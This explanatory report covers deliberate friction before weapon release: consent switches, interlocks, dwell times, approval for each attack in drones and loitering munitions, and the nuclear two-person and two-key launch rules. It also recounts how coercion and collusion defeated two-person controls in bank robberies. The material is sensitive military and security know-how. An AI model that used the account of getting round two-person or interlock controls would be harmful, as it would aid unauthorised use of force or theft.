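# Confirmation steps, two-person rules and deliberate delay before weapon release

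## What is deliberate friction before firing, and which errors is it meant to stop?

Deliberate friction is any step, delay or extra person that an organisation adds to slow an action so that it gets more thought. Armed forces place it between the decision to fire a weapon and the firing itself. A consent switch, for example, is a physical or on-screen control that an operator must activate before the weapon will release. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act or agree, and an enforced dwell time is a minimum period that must pass before an approval takes effect. Commanders can also require a separate human decision for each attack, where one decision might otherwise cover many targets. Hospitals and software designers use similar measures, and much of the best evidence on whether they work comes from those fields.

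### One engagement from detection to release

Suppose a pilot and a sensor operator are flying an armed drone from a cabin on the ground. The sensor operator sees a truck on a road, and the crew decide that it matches their description of an enemy vehicle. The sensor operator locks the aiming mark on the truck, a commander gives permission to attack, and the pilot arms a missile and presses the release. The missile takes some seconds to arrive, and with some weapons the crew can still steer it aside during that time.

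Friction can be added at any of these points. Before the crew decide what the truck is, a procedure can make each of them commit to a judgement alone. Once they have locked on, a second person can examine the picture and agree or refuse. After the commander gives permission, the system can delay the release for, say, ten seconds. At the moment of firing, the pilot may have to lift a guard and press a consent switch, or answer a prompt on the screen. The timing of the step matters because the person carrying it out has only the information visible at that point. A guard over the release button, for example, does not correct a misidentification the crew made two minutes earlier.

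### Slips, mistakes and unauthorised acts

Psychologists who study error sort it by intention. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, James Reason first asks whether the person intended to act and, if so, whether the action went as planned. If it did not, the error is a slip, or a lapse if the cause was a forgotten step. If the action went as planned but failed to achieve its aim, the plan was probably at fault, and Reason calls the error a mistake. Donald Norman defines a slip as "the performance of an action that was not what was intended", a definition engineers still use in work such as *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices*.

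A drone pilot who reaches for the camera control but presses the weapon release has made a slip. A pilot who deliberately fires at a truck, believing it carries fighters when it carries farm workers, has made a mistake. In an unauthorised act, the person knows what they are doing but has no right to do it, as when a pilot fires without permission.

These types of error can be harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. *Reducing number entry errors*, a study of how people type figures into machines, gives the example of someone filling in an expenses spreadsheet. Inflating the claim is a deliberate violation, copying correctly from the wrong receipt is a mistake, and hitting the wrong key is a slip. But a malformed number with a stray decimal point could come from any of the three, and the entry alone is not enough to tell which. Britain's Health and Safety Executive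 (HSE) similarly warns investigators that some errors will not fit a single category.

A false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 shows why the type of error matters for a confirmation step, the separate action by which an operator approves something already selected. An operator issued the alert to the public and confirmed it. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) leaves open whether this was a slip or a mistake, and adds that the software could easily have led to slips in either case. Officials have since revised the software and the procedures. If the operator had picked the wrong item from a menu, the confirmation was a chance to notice, and it failed. If the operator believed that a real attack was under way, the confirmation could not have stopped the error, since a person who believes in the attack will confirm the alert.

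Misidentification is also hard to classify in this scheme. Reason puts it among the slips and lapses, as a failure of recognition. His example is a train driver who sees a red signal as green after many green signals at the same spot. People doing familiar tasks, he writes, sometimes "accept a crude match to what is expected, even when it is wrong". For weapon release, it makes more sense to count the misidentified truck as a mistake, because by the time the crew reach the firing controls they intend to hit what is under the aiming mark.

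The main forms of friction bear on these errors very unevenly.

| Step | Slip | Mistake | Unauthorised act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded switch or consent switch | One stray movement no longer fires the weapon | No effect: the operator works both controls on purpose | No effect on a person who has access to both controls |
| Prompt that names the selected target | Can expose a wrong selection, if the operator reads it | Little effect unless the prompt brings new information | No effect |
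| Second person who must agree | Can notice a wrong selection | Can correct it, if that person judges from the evidence and not from the first person's answer | Stops a lone actor, though not two people who collude |
| Enforced dwell time | Leaves time to notice and cancel | Helps only if someone uses the time to look again | Leaves time for others to step in, if they are watching |

Confirmation steps are weakest against mistakes, and Reason's account of how people carry out an intention helps to explain why. A person forms a plan, holds it in memory, executes it and checks from time to time that it is going as intended. Most confirmation steps add another such check. They compare the action with the plan, so they don't catch a false belief within the plan. A University of Alberta teaching slide on human error gives the example of a user who asks to delete a file called "masterpiece", answers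 yes to two successive requests for confirmation, and then regrets it. In his discussion of confirmation messages in *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman also treats closing the wrong window by a slip separately from closing it by a mistake.

HSE recommends different remedies for slips, mistakes and violations. It says training cannot eliminate slips, because highly trained people make them in familiar tasks, but better design can make them rarer. For mistakes it recommends training based on good procedures, which happens long before anyone touches a switch. For violations it advises designing them out, raising the chance of detection, and making sure that the rules are practical. HSE also notes that violations are rarely malicious and usually come from a wish to get the job done. A two-person rule guards against a rogue pilot, but it may well lead well-meaning crews to find a way around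 it because it slows them down.

These categories come from everyday life, factories and medicine. They apply reasonably well to weapons, since people press the wrong button in much the same way in a hospital and a cockpit. But an enemy uses decoys and camouflage to deceive, while nurses don't face drugs deliberately disguised as other drugs. Mistakes therefore probably make up a larger share of errors in combat, which would make the steps that work best against slips less useful there.

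### Software that proposes, and weapons that wait or do not wait

A growing part of what a crew believes about a target comes from software. A decision-support system sorts information and presents options to a person, who decides. In a military setting, it may flag objects in a video feed, rank them or propose a target for attack. Such a system is not autonomous in itself. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) explains this for the case in which software detects and classifies a target and a human operator decides whether to engage. Human judgement then enters at the approval step.

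These tools are already common. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon projects that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project's AI in operations.

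Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. It turns a software error into a human mistake when the program marks the wrong truck and the operator believes it, then carries out every later step as intended. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* lists automation bias, fatigue and overload among the operator's difficulties and warns that interfaces which hide uncertainty make intervention "more symbolic than substantive", but it gives no figures. Puscas adds the opposite error, in which people trust a system too little and ignore it when it is right. Presentation may matter too. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the international law scholar Lena Trabucco suggests that an operator might respond differently to a 95 per cent probability that the target is hostile than to a 5 per cent probability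 that it is not, though the two are the same estimate. A later section covers experiments that have tested automation bias directly.

How much an approval step can do also depends on what happens if the human does nothing. Some weapons need a person's approval for each attack, while others attack unless a person stops them. Writers often describe these as having a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". The US policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) makes a closely related distinction. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need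 an Overhaul* reported that the White House had told the Pentagon in a memorandum to review and update these definitions within 90 days.

Trabucco's essay opens with an invented case. A drone alerts its operators to a vehicle carrying enemy forces, predicts that it will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests authority to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, having received neither approval nor refusal, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. The drone would have held fire if it had needed approval, but it was set to fire unless refused, so the hesitation that friction aims to produce protected nobody. With a weapon of this sort, friction can help only by delaying the machine so that the supervisor has longer to object. The supervisor must also be watching, and HSE counts it a common error in safety planning to assume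 that an operator will always be present, detect the problem and act at once.

Which arrangement applies depends partly on choice, not just engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator supervising. But the operator must make the final call on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's article on the definitions. This approval step is friction in the strict sense, since the drone could apparently operate without it.

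### The dispute, and two measures for settling it

Supporters of friction argue that it gives operators time to use their judgement. A person who has to stop, look again or persuade a colleague will sometimes notice that they are aiming at the wrong truck. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, made a positive action by a human operator one of its conditions for "meaningful human control". Such a requirement does little unless the operator also thinks about whether to fire.

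Opponents of deliberate friction argue that it becomes a habit that takes time and adds nothing. *Reducing number entry errors* observes that skilled users pay less attention to outcomes that should be routine, and weapon crews train until their actions are routine. UXmatters describes a capture slip, in which a better-learned sequence replaces the intended one, and a confirmation that an operator has given five hundred times is very well learned. Trabucco separately objects that the advantage of an autonomous weapon lies in removing slow and fallible human decisions at the moment of attack, and that requiring a person to approve each attack cancels that advantage.

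Officials have some sympathy with the complaint about time. In a memorandum signed in September 2026 and summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment. The memorandum covers the paperwork for getting this equipment to operators and leaves the rules on its operational use unchanged, so it is evidence of impatience with delay in general but not evidence about firing controls.

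Both camps make testable claims, and two measures recur in the sections that follow. The first is the share of wrong engagements that a step catches. A wrong engagement here is an attack that nobody authorised, or one that the responsible commander would have refused had he or she known the facts. This is somewhat wider than what the Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The Department's term describes slips exactly but fits mistakes rather badly, since the crew did intend to hit the truck and were wrong only about who was in it.

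The other measure is how long the step takes, counted from when the crew are otherwise ready to fire. If the step prevents a valid attack, that counts as a delay that lasted longer than the opportunity to attack. Without this measure, the best safeguard would be a weapon that never fires. The Department of Defense rules out that interpretation in its definition, under which reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

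If a fraction *p* of proposed attacks is wrong, and a step catches a share *c* of those while adding *t* seconds to every attack, the delay per error caught is *t* / (*p* × *c*). As an invented example, if one attack in fifty is wrong and an eight-second step catches a quarter of the wrong ones, the delay is 8 / (0.02 × 0.25), or 1,600 seconds. That is a little under half an hour for each wrong attack prevented, which seems worthwhile. If only one attack in five hundred is wrong, the delay rises to nearly four and a half hours per error caught, and operators will go through some two thousand confirmations between catches, which makes it easy for confirming to become a habit.

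An average can mislead, though, because the same delay matters more in some cases than in others. An eight-second delay makes almost no difference against a parked truck in open desert. In Trabucco's fifteen-second case, it takes up more than half the time available, and a twenty-second pause would amount to a decision not to fire.

The share of errors a step catches is much harder to observe than the delay it adds. The delay can be timed, but an error caught before firing does no damage and often goes unreported. A count of bad strikes therefore includes only the errors that got through. Reason observes that in accident data generally, near misses and small deviations are plentiful but come with little explanation, while disasters are thoroughly documented but rare. To measure the share of errors caught, researchers usually have to plant errors and see who notices, which is far easier with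 drug doses and computer warnings than with missiles.

Such a test could distinguish between the rival claims. If friction gives people time to use their judgement, they should catch more planted errors when a step gives them longer or makes them look again, and they should still catch them after hundreds of uses. If people come to complete the step out of habit, the share of errors they catch should fall with repetition while most of the delay remains.

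## How do consent switches, prompts and enforced pauses work on a weapon system?

Firing a weapon usually takes several actions, and an interlock keeps the last one from having any effect until the earlier ones are complete. The arrangement differs between a strike aircraft, a drone and a munition that flies itself into the target, mainly in how much the operator can still see and change when giving consent.

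### Crewed aircraft and computed release

A pilot flying alone in a strike aircraft has orders to bomb the truck from the earlier example. The steps and their order vary between aircraft, but the pilot typically sets the master arm switch, selects a weapon, designates the target and presses the release button.

The master arm switch connects or disconnects the release circuits. While it is at "safe", accidentally pressing the release button has no effect. Pilots normally move it to "arm" only as they approach the target. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) defines a system as armed when only one function remains that would set it off. The switch therefore guards against slips for most of the flight, but not in the last minute or so, when the pilot is busiest.

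Next the pilot chooses which weapon to use and how many to drop, and mistakes are easy to make here. In 2007 the Department of Defense gave the example of an operator who fires a ground robot's machine gun, thinking a smoke grenade is selected, because the robot doesn't indicate which weapon is active. Its remedy, for both crewed and uncrewed systems, was to show the operator which weapon is about to fire.

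The pilot designates the target by using a targeting camera to place a marker on the truck, or by entering the truck's coordinates. The aircraft's computer then aims at that point, whatever is there. Finally, the pilot presses a button on the control stick.

Timing that last step is difficult with an unguided bomb. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped in level flight from height *h* falls for *t* = √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At speed *v* it travels *v* × *t* metres forward in that time. From 3,000 metres at 200 metres per second, it falls for about 25 seconds and lands almost five kilometres ahead of the release point. Releasing it a quarter of a second early or late, roughly a person's reaction time, moves the impact by 50 metres.

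In computed release, the computer times the drop. The pilot designates the target, steers along a line on the display and holds down the release button. The computer keeps comparing the distance to the target with the distance the bomb would travel, and releases the bomb when the two match. If the pilot lets go of the button first, the bomb stays on the aircraft. Aircrews call this mode a continuously computed release point. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists "timing when to fire" as one of the functions in an engagement, alongside tracking and ranking targets.

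The pilot holds the button to consent to a release, but doesn't choose its exact moment. Letting go withdraws consent, and takes no thought and no search for another control. But while holding the button, the pilot is following a steering line and may not be looking at the target at all. In another common mode, the display marks where the bomb would land if it dropped now, and the pilot presses the button as the mark reaches the target. This keeps the pilot's eyes on the target, but a single press both gives consent and sets the timing.

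### Remotely piloted aircraft

The drone crew in the earlier example divide these steps. The pilot arms and fires the weapon. The sensor operator aims it and, if the missile is laser-guided, keeps the laser on the truck until impact.

Dividing the work between a pilot and a sensor operator gives the sensor operator some power to stop an attack. The sensor operator can object before the pilot fires, and can sometimes steer the missile into empty ground afterwards. This is a two-person rule only if the equipment or the procedure makes release depend on both people. Otherwise, the pilot can fire despite the sensor operator's objection.

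Distance also adds delay, though not as a deliberate safeguard. If the picture and the command together lag by two seconds, a truck moving at 15 metres per second will be 30 metres from where the crew saw it when the command takes effect. The crew also know the scene only through the equipment. Puscas notes that a remote operator's whole sensory connection with the machine passes through the interface.

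In a 2007 guide, the Department of Defense described a drone that loses its communication link after its crew have energised its weapons and commanded it to fire. If the link returns while the drone is flying home, the drone could still carry out the old command, so its designers must decide in advance whether it will. The Department advised that the drone and its weapons should return to an expected state, and that designers should consider limiting how long an undelivered command stays valid. The guide's replacement, *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), suggests a time of validity for every safety-significant command.

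### Loitering munitions that ask for approval

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead inside. It circles until its operator or its software finds a target, then dives into it and explodes.

Some loitering munitions ask for approval before they attack. The operator launches the munition towards an area and watches video from its camera. Software may draw a box around a truck and ask whether to attack it. If the operator approves, the munition dives, and if the operator does nothing, it keeps circling. Some models also let the operator call off the dive. A dive of 500 metres at 50 metres per second lasts ten seconds, and during that time the truck grows larger in the picture. The operator may therefore notice a mistake that was not visible at the moment of approval, and can still abort. In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense calls an abort capability necessary if an uncrewed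 system is about to engage a friendly target.

A circling munition drains its battery while it waits, even when the software imposes no deadline. Jamming may also cut the link before the operator can answer. Both problems give commanders a reason to move the consent step earlier.

The Department's guidance allows for this. For example, an operator might launch the system and consent to fire later, or the launch itself might count as authorisation to engage. The same munition could work either way, but an operator who consents at launch may never have seen the truck. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as the core problem with autonomous weapons, whose users do not know the specific target, time or place of the attack. It recommends combining human supervision with limits on the types of target and on where and for how long the weapon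 operates.

### Separate messages in the right order

The US precepts for uncrewed systems are general safety goals that designers can meet in different ways. They are guidance, but programme managers should document any departure with an engineering reason, and the official responsible for accepting the risk should review it. The August 2021 edition appears to be the most recent. It cites the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and predates the 2023 version.

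The central rule on firing calls for "a minimum of two independent and unique validated messages in the proper sequence". One message arms the weapon and the other fires it. The controller must produce each message with a separate action, and the system should check their order before acting. Each weapon should also have its own identifier and ignore arming or firing commands that lack it.

In 2007 the Department of Defense named two things this rule forbids. An uncrewed system cannot receive an arm command and then fire automatically in response, because the second step would depend on the first. A system that has already selected a target also cannot treat an arm command as the signal to fire, because the messages would be out of sequence. The Department said the purpose was to ensure that no single failure could both arm and fire a weapon.

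The chance of a false arm message and a false fire message occurring on the same mission depends heavily on whether their causes are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that faults produce each false message once in 10,000 missions. If the faults are unrelated, both messages will occur on the same mission about once in 100 million missions. But if one in a hundred of the faults that produce a false arm message also produces a false fire message, both will occur about once in a million missions.

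A mistaken operator is like that shared fault, because one false belief leads them to send both messages. The rule requires two actions, but one person can perform both. The two-key launch of nuclear missiles, covered in the next section, divides the actions between people.

The rule has become less prominent. In 2007 it was a numbered precept. In 2021 the Department of Defense moved it into the detailed considerations under a broader precept on preventing unintended release, so someone who reads only the list of precepts will no longer see it. The Department also changed "shall" to "should", but this probably means little, since it made the same change in the other design precepts.

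In the 2021 guide, the messages come from a "control entity", which may be a human or software. Under another precept, weapons should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a control entity under criteria that the operator has set or checked beforehand. The Department prefers human control over firing but does not require it here. Elsewhere in the guide, it advises against giving AI control of engaging and firing. These statements are consistent if the consenting software follows fixed rules that engineers can test. The guide calls such a review point a "deterministic checkpoint", where a person or a program can approve or stop what the rest of the software has planned.

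In a Navy example from 2007, some warships have a mode called AUTO-SPECIAL. Once the crew enable it, the system detects aircraft and missiles, determines which are threats, assigns weapons and keeps engaging until it has destroyed the targets, all without further human input. The Department of Defense listed this among its examples for the two-message rule. The crew still take a deliberate step, but they do so when they enable the mode, perhaps long before any target appears.

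### Guards and prompts

Physical guards are older and simpler. The American military standard for the design of controls and displays is MIL-STD-1472, whose current edition is *Human Engineering* (2020). A notice to an earlier edition, *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* (1992), required a channel or cover guard wherever preventing accidental operation was essential. The control also had to indicate clearly that it had worked, for example with a click, a snap or a light.

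Under the 1992 wording, an open guard must not obstruct the control it protects or the controls beside it. This lets a crew fire without fumbling, but the guard offers no protection once raised, even if an operator raised it early to save time.

Unlike a guard, a prompt on a screen can give the operator information at the moment of consent. *MIL-STD-1472F*, another superseded edition, required displays to give operators enough information for the mission but only what they needed for specific actions or decisions. Signals had to stay visible long enough for people to detect them under the expected workload. Designers were also to avoid flashing text that people had to read, and to flash a symbol beside it instead.

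By these rules, a prompt that names the selected weapon, shows the truck and gives the age of the picture would be more useful than a box that reads only "Fire?". The age matters because the truck may have moved or someone else may have arrived since the picture was taken. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide recommends a time stamp on the sensor data used to select a target. A later section covers whether people keep reading even a good prompt after hundreds of uses.

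### Six designs and what they ask of the operator

Most confirmation steps on weapons use one of six designs or combine several of them. The table shows what the operator must do in each.

| Design | Hands | Attention | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single press | One movement | Very little: the operator can press while looking elsewhere | Which weapon is selected and whether it is live, unless a display shows both |
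| Press and hold | Steady pressure, often while steering | Continuous, though often on the steering and not the target | Very little |
| Two-step arm and fire | Two controls in a fixed order | A brief shift from one control to the other | Whether the weapon is already armed, and to make it safe afterwards |
| Typed or spoken confirmation | Typing occupies at least one hand; speech leaves both free | The operator must take in a name, number or code | The operator holds that detail for a few seconds |
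| Timed lockout | Nothing until the control unlocks | The operator must keep watching with nothing to do | Why the target seemed valid, and any doubt to settle during the wait |
| Approval that expires | A second approval if the first runs out | The operator must watch the time remaining | Whether the approval still stands |

A single press suits a weapon that must fire at once, such as a gun defending a ship against an incoming missile, but it does almost nothing to stop slips unless an interlock comes before it. Press and hold protects better against an accidental knock, because a brief touch does not release the weapon. The operator can also cancel by letting go.

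Two-step designs work best when the two movements differ. If the arm and fire buttons are identical and side by side, an operator can press both in one practised motion. The 2021 guide gives the example of a ground robot whose smoke grenades need several actions to fire, so one accidental touch has no effect. But a second step also adds a new risk, because an operator may arm the weapon, lose the target and forget to return the switch to safe. A single accidental press could then fire the weapon.

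Typed and spoken confirmation are the only designs here that require the operator to produce information about the target. Typing the last three digits of a target number takes more thought than pressing "yes", and a wrong digit can reveal that the operator has the wrong target in mind. But the check covers only what the operator types, so an operator can pass it by correctly copying the number of a farm truck that the screen labels as an enemy vehicle. Speaking the details aloud lets a colleague hear an error, and exchanges between aircraft and ground controllers rely on this, as a later section explains.

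A timed lockout, a form of enforced dwell time, prevents a weapon from firing until a set period has passed. Approval can also expire after a set time, so that nobody fires on an old decision. A designer could use both, for instance by accepting approval only after five seconds and cancelling it after thirty.

How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the facts behind it can change. If a commander approves an attack on a truck at a specific location, and the truck moves at 15 metres per second, it will be 50 metres away in little more than three seconds. Approval to attack that particular truck can last longer if the crew never lose sight of it. A bunker's position may stay correct for months while the people inside change within minutes, so an expiry time based on position alone would be far too long.

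*Minimal Effort, Maximum Impact*, a 2026 workshop paper by three designers outside the military (Wester, Schneiders and Anthis), sorts such measures by how firmly they restrain the user. It classes waits, explanations, warnings and requests to reflect as soft frictions, and measures that restrict access, cap the number of actions, refuse a command or delay it until some condition is met as hard frictions. The three devised the list for people who operate fighting humanoid robots and present it as speculative. It fits weapons imperfectly, because a wait that is soft in a game amounts to a refusal in combat if the opportunity to fire passes before the wait ends.

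### Does any fielded weapon enforce a minimum decision time?

None of the 36 numbered precepts in the 2021 guide sets a minimum time for thought before firing. The time limits the Department of Defense recommends mostly concern how long a command stays valid, or how long a system may go without contact before it returns to a safe state. It also advises crews to load or energise weapons as late as possible, which shortens the period in which an armed weapon could go off by accident.

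Two passages come closer to protecting time for a decision. One of the Department's examples of safe operation is leaving enough time to regain control of a robotic convoy after civilians enter its path. The Department also suggests that a checkpoint could confirm that the software makes decisions at a pace compatible with doing the task well. Neither passage specifies a number of seconds or requires a lock on the firing control.

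The delays built into weapons serve purposes other than giving the operator time to reconsider. Many fuzes do not arm until the munition is clear of the launcher, which protects the crew from their own warhead. In a computed release, the pilot may hold the button for several seconds, but the time depends on distance and speed and may be only an instant if the pilot presses late.

It is therefore unclear whether any fielded weapon is built not to fire until a set decision time has passed. The precepts guide designers and do not describe the software of particular weapons, so a weapon could have this kind of delay even though the precepts do not include one. The omission suggests only that the Pentagon's general safety guidance for uncrewed systems does not call for such a timer.

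## How does the two-person rule for nuclear weapons work, and what does it protect against?

A two-person rule divides the steps between people, unlike the two-message rule for uncrewed weapons, which one operator can satisfy alone. It is best known from nuclear weapons, where American forces apply it to storage, maintenance and guard duty as well as to launch. The idea is older than nuclear weapons and began as a protection against theft.

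### From gold safes to warheads

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) traces the history of the practice for Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons. Its earliest clear case dates from 1855, when the South-Eastern Railway carried £12,000 of gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, each with its own key. The company kept the keys off the train so that nobody could open the safes on the way. Edward Ager, a career criminal, stole the gold anyway. A railway employee gave him a wax impression of one key, and he took an impression of the other, which railway staff kept in an unlocked cupboard in Folkestone. The locks worked, but the railway had not protected either key well.

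American banks later made the idea routine. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever a vault was opened or closed. It also wanted a second person to check the hour set on any time lock, a device that keeps a vault shut until a set time, even to someone with the right combination. The committee was mainly worried about lawsuits from customers who claimed something was missing. It complained that attendants often handled both keys to a safe deposit box while the customer was out of sight. By 1914 one company could tell the courts that opening a box ordinarily took two keys or combinations, one belonging to the customer and the other to the company.

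It is unclear how the practice got from banks to the armed forces. Pedersen found no military document about it from before 1962. He theorizes that other industries copied the banks, but military planners could easily have arrived at the same idea themselves.

In June 1962 President Kennedy issued a memorandum on permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes: to stop an individual psychotic, to satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat, and to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Some early locks used split knowledge, in which two people each set half the code and neither knew the whole.

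### Who counts as the second person

The U.S. Air Force calls its version the Two-Person Concept. According to *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), its purpose is to stop anyone working alone from doing something wrong or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or a certified critical component. Units mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any operation or task.

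The rule requires each member of the team to have passed a reliability programme, which examines matters such as mental stability and trustworthiness. Each must also have completed safety training, know the safety requirements of the task, have been assigned to it, and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act promptly. Pedersen points out that an earlier Navy-sponsored report, from 1979, included a two-man rule without this last condition. Without it, a guard who doesn't understand the work could watch a technician sabotage a weapon without noticing.

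The Air Force counts it as a violation when a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing happens. But a team member may step out of sight into a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the rest of the team know where that person is. Guards who control entry to a zone cannot form a team with someone inside it, and two people who hold only interim reliability certificates cannot form a team.

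The rule does not apply in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security. The Air Force specifies that war-plan exercises are not emergencies, presumably because crews under time pressure could otherwise use an exercise as an excuse to skip the second person. It has since moved these rules into a broader instruction, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which also requires a safety briefing for everyone who enters a no-lone zone.

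The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) sets the same core requirement across the armed forces. At least two authorised people who can detect errors must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. In an emergency, personnel may depart from safety rules, including this one, but they may never use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

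A second person cannot always be present, as in a single-seat aircraft. The Air Force's 2013 rules barred pilots with only an interim certificate from flying such an aircraft when it was loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot could fly one alone. Protection against misuse by that pilot has to come from something else, such as a coded lock on the bomb.

### How two officers launch a missile

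The United States keeps its Minuteman III missiles in underground silos, and crews control them from separate underground centres. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), two certified officers must be on duty in each centre. One may sleep for part of the shift, but both must be awake at sensitive times, for instance when most visitors are present. Both officers must authenticate a launch order, by checking that it comes from someone entitled to give it, before they may send the commands that enable and launch the missile.

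Engineers can also make it physically hard for one person to do both jobs. On the Titan II, an older American missile, the crew had to turn two keys at the same time. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) cites the journalist Eric Schlosser's account that the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

Two officers in one centre could still conspire, so a launch normally takes matching commands from two centres. In normal operations, at least two centres must also be able to monitor each missile and block its launch, and a crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must start blocking it immediately. If only one centre can still monitor and block a missile, the Air Force requires either stricter controls on that centre or a lock on the missile itself.

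A launch command from a single centre starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, so that the other crews have time to notice and block it. This is a clear example of an enforced dwell time on a fielded weapon, though it isn't meant to give the crew who sent the command time to reconsider. The wording also implies that a single command could take effect if nobody blocked it before the timer ran out. The other crews' silence would then count as consent, as it does with a weapon that attacks unless its supervisor objects.

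Submarines relied more heavily on the number of people involved in a launch. According to a 1987 Brookings Institution study that Pedersen summarises, American submarine-based nuclear weapons had no permissive action links then. The whole crew heard that a launch order had arrived, and two teams of officers verified it. Crew members who had no part in the launch sequence held the launch keys and handed them over only after the order was verified.

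### Checking that an order is authentic

All these checks concern the source of the order. The missile safety rules include no step where either officer considers whether launching is a good idea. The Department of Defense defines an unauthorised launch as a deliberate launch or release before the execution of an emergency war order, so a launch on a valid order counts as authorised even if the reasons for the order are wrong.

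The two-person rule protects against an officer who decides to start a war alone, because the other officer can refuse and other launch centres can block the command. It doesn't protect against a mistake made before the order reaches the officers. If a president orders an attack because a faulty warning system reports incoming missiles, both officers could check the order, find it authentic and launch.

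The rule can also help catch honest mistakes during maintenance. The Air Force's definition covers incorrect acts as well as unauthorised ones, and a technician may well notice that a colleague has skipped a step. The next sections draw on air strikes and hospitals to examine how often a second person catches such errors.

A drone's pilot and sensor operator can both see a targeted truck, so either of them could notice that it is carrying farm workers. Missile officers see no picture of the target, so the two-officer launch provides very little evidence about whether a second person would catch a misidentification. It does provide evidence about rogue acts, but those are probably a much smaller part of the problem in conventional strikes.

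### Coercion and collusion

Two-person control assumes that the two people will not cooperate in wrongdoing, either willingly (collusion) or under threat (coercion). Pedersen opens his history with two robberies in which threats defeated two-person control.

In November 1983 six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Two guards each held keys to the vault and knew part of its combination, so neither could open it alone. An employee working with the robbers had told them who the two guards were. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both men and threatened to kill them until they opened the vault, then took three tons of gold. Splitting the combination had kept either guard from stealing the gold alone, but it also meant the robbers had to threaten only two people.

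In December 2004 a gang took hostages from the families of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast, Chris Ward and his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. Both men had keys to the vault. They went to work as usual the next day, waited until their colleagues had left, and let the robbers in to take £26.5 million. Police later arrested Ward on suspicion of conspiracy, and a court found him not guilty. The gang coerced both men, but Pedersen does not establish that the vault needed both their keys, so this is a less clear failure of two-person control.

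Screening staff offers limited protection against coercion. Reliability programmes check for crime, debt, drug use and mental illness, and an honest guard with a family would pass. Pedersen observes that employers have long looked for honesty and prudence in such staff, while the historical record shows no comparable attention to how easily someone could coerce them. The Belfast gang used people's attachment to their families, which most employers would count as a good sign.

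Even a very strict two-person rule fails if the two people collude. The computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built a system that accepted a change to a computer only if two administrators separately made the same change. To test it, they asked users to plant a back door, a hidden way into the system. Each user chose a different method or location, so the system detected every back door. Pedersen notes that colluding administrators could get past this check by agreeing on the back door in advance.

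The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that people working under a two-person rule switch partners, mainly to reduce complacency. Switching also makes a conspiracy harder to plan if the conspirators cannot predict when they will work together.

Another defence against coercion is to take the power to act away from the people on site. A guard cannot open a time-locked vault before the set hour, even under threat. A coded lock protects a nuclear weapon in much the same way, as long as its custodians do not know the code. In both cases, attackers gain little by threatening the two authorised people.

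Requiring more people to act makes a conspiracy harder, but it also creates more ways for a legitimate action to fail. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to divide a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it and fewer reveal nothing. Suppose each keyholder is unavailable one time in twenty. If two particular people must both act, a legitimate action fails about 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²). If any two of three people can act, it fails only when at least two are missing, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. But a robber could then threaten any of three pairs of people, instead of only one pair.

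### One person at the top

The controls on a missile crew do not apply to the president, who gives the order. Under American military doctrine, "the President retains sole authority for the execution and termination of nuclear operations" (quoted in Wellerstein 2019, *NC3 Decision Making*). The practice goes back to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when President Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express authority. It became written policy in 1948.

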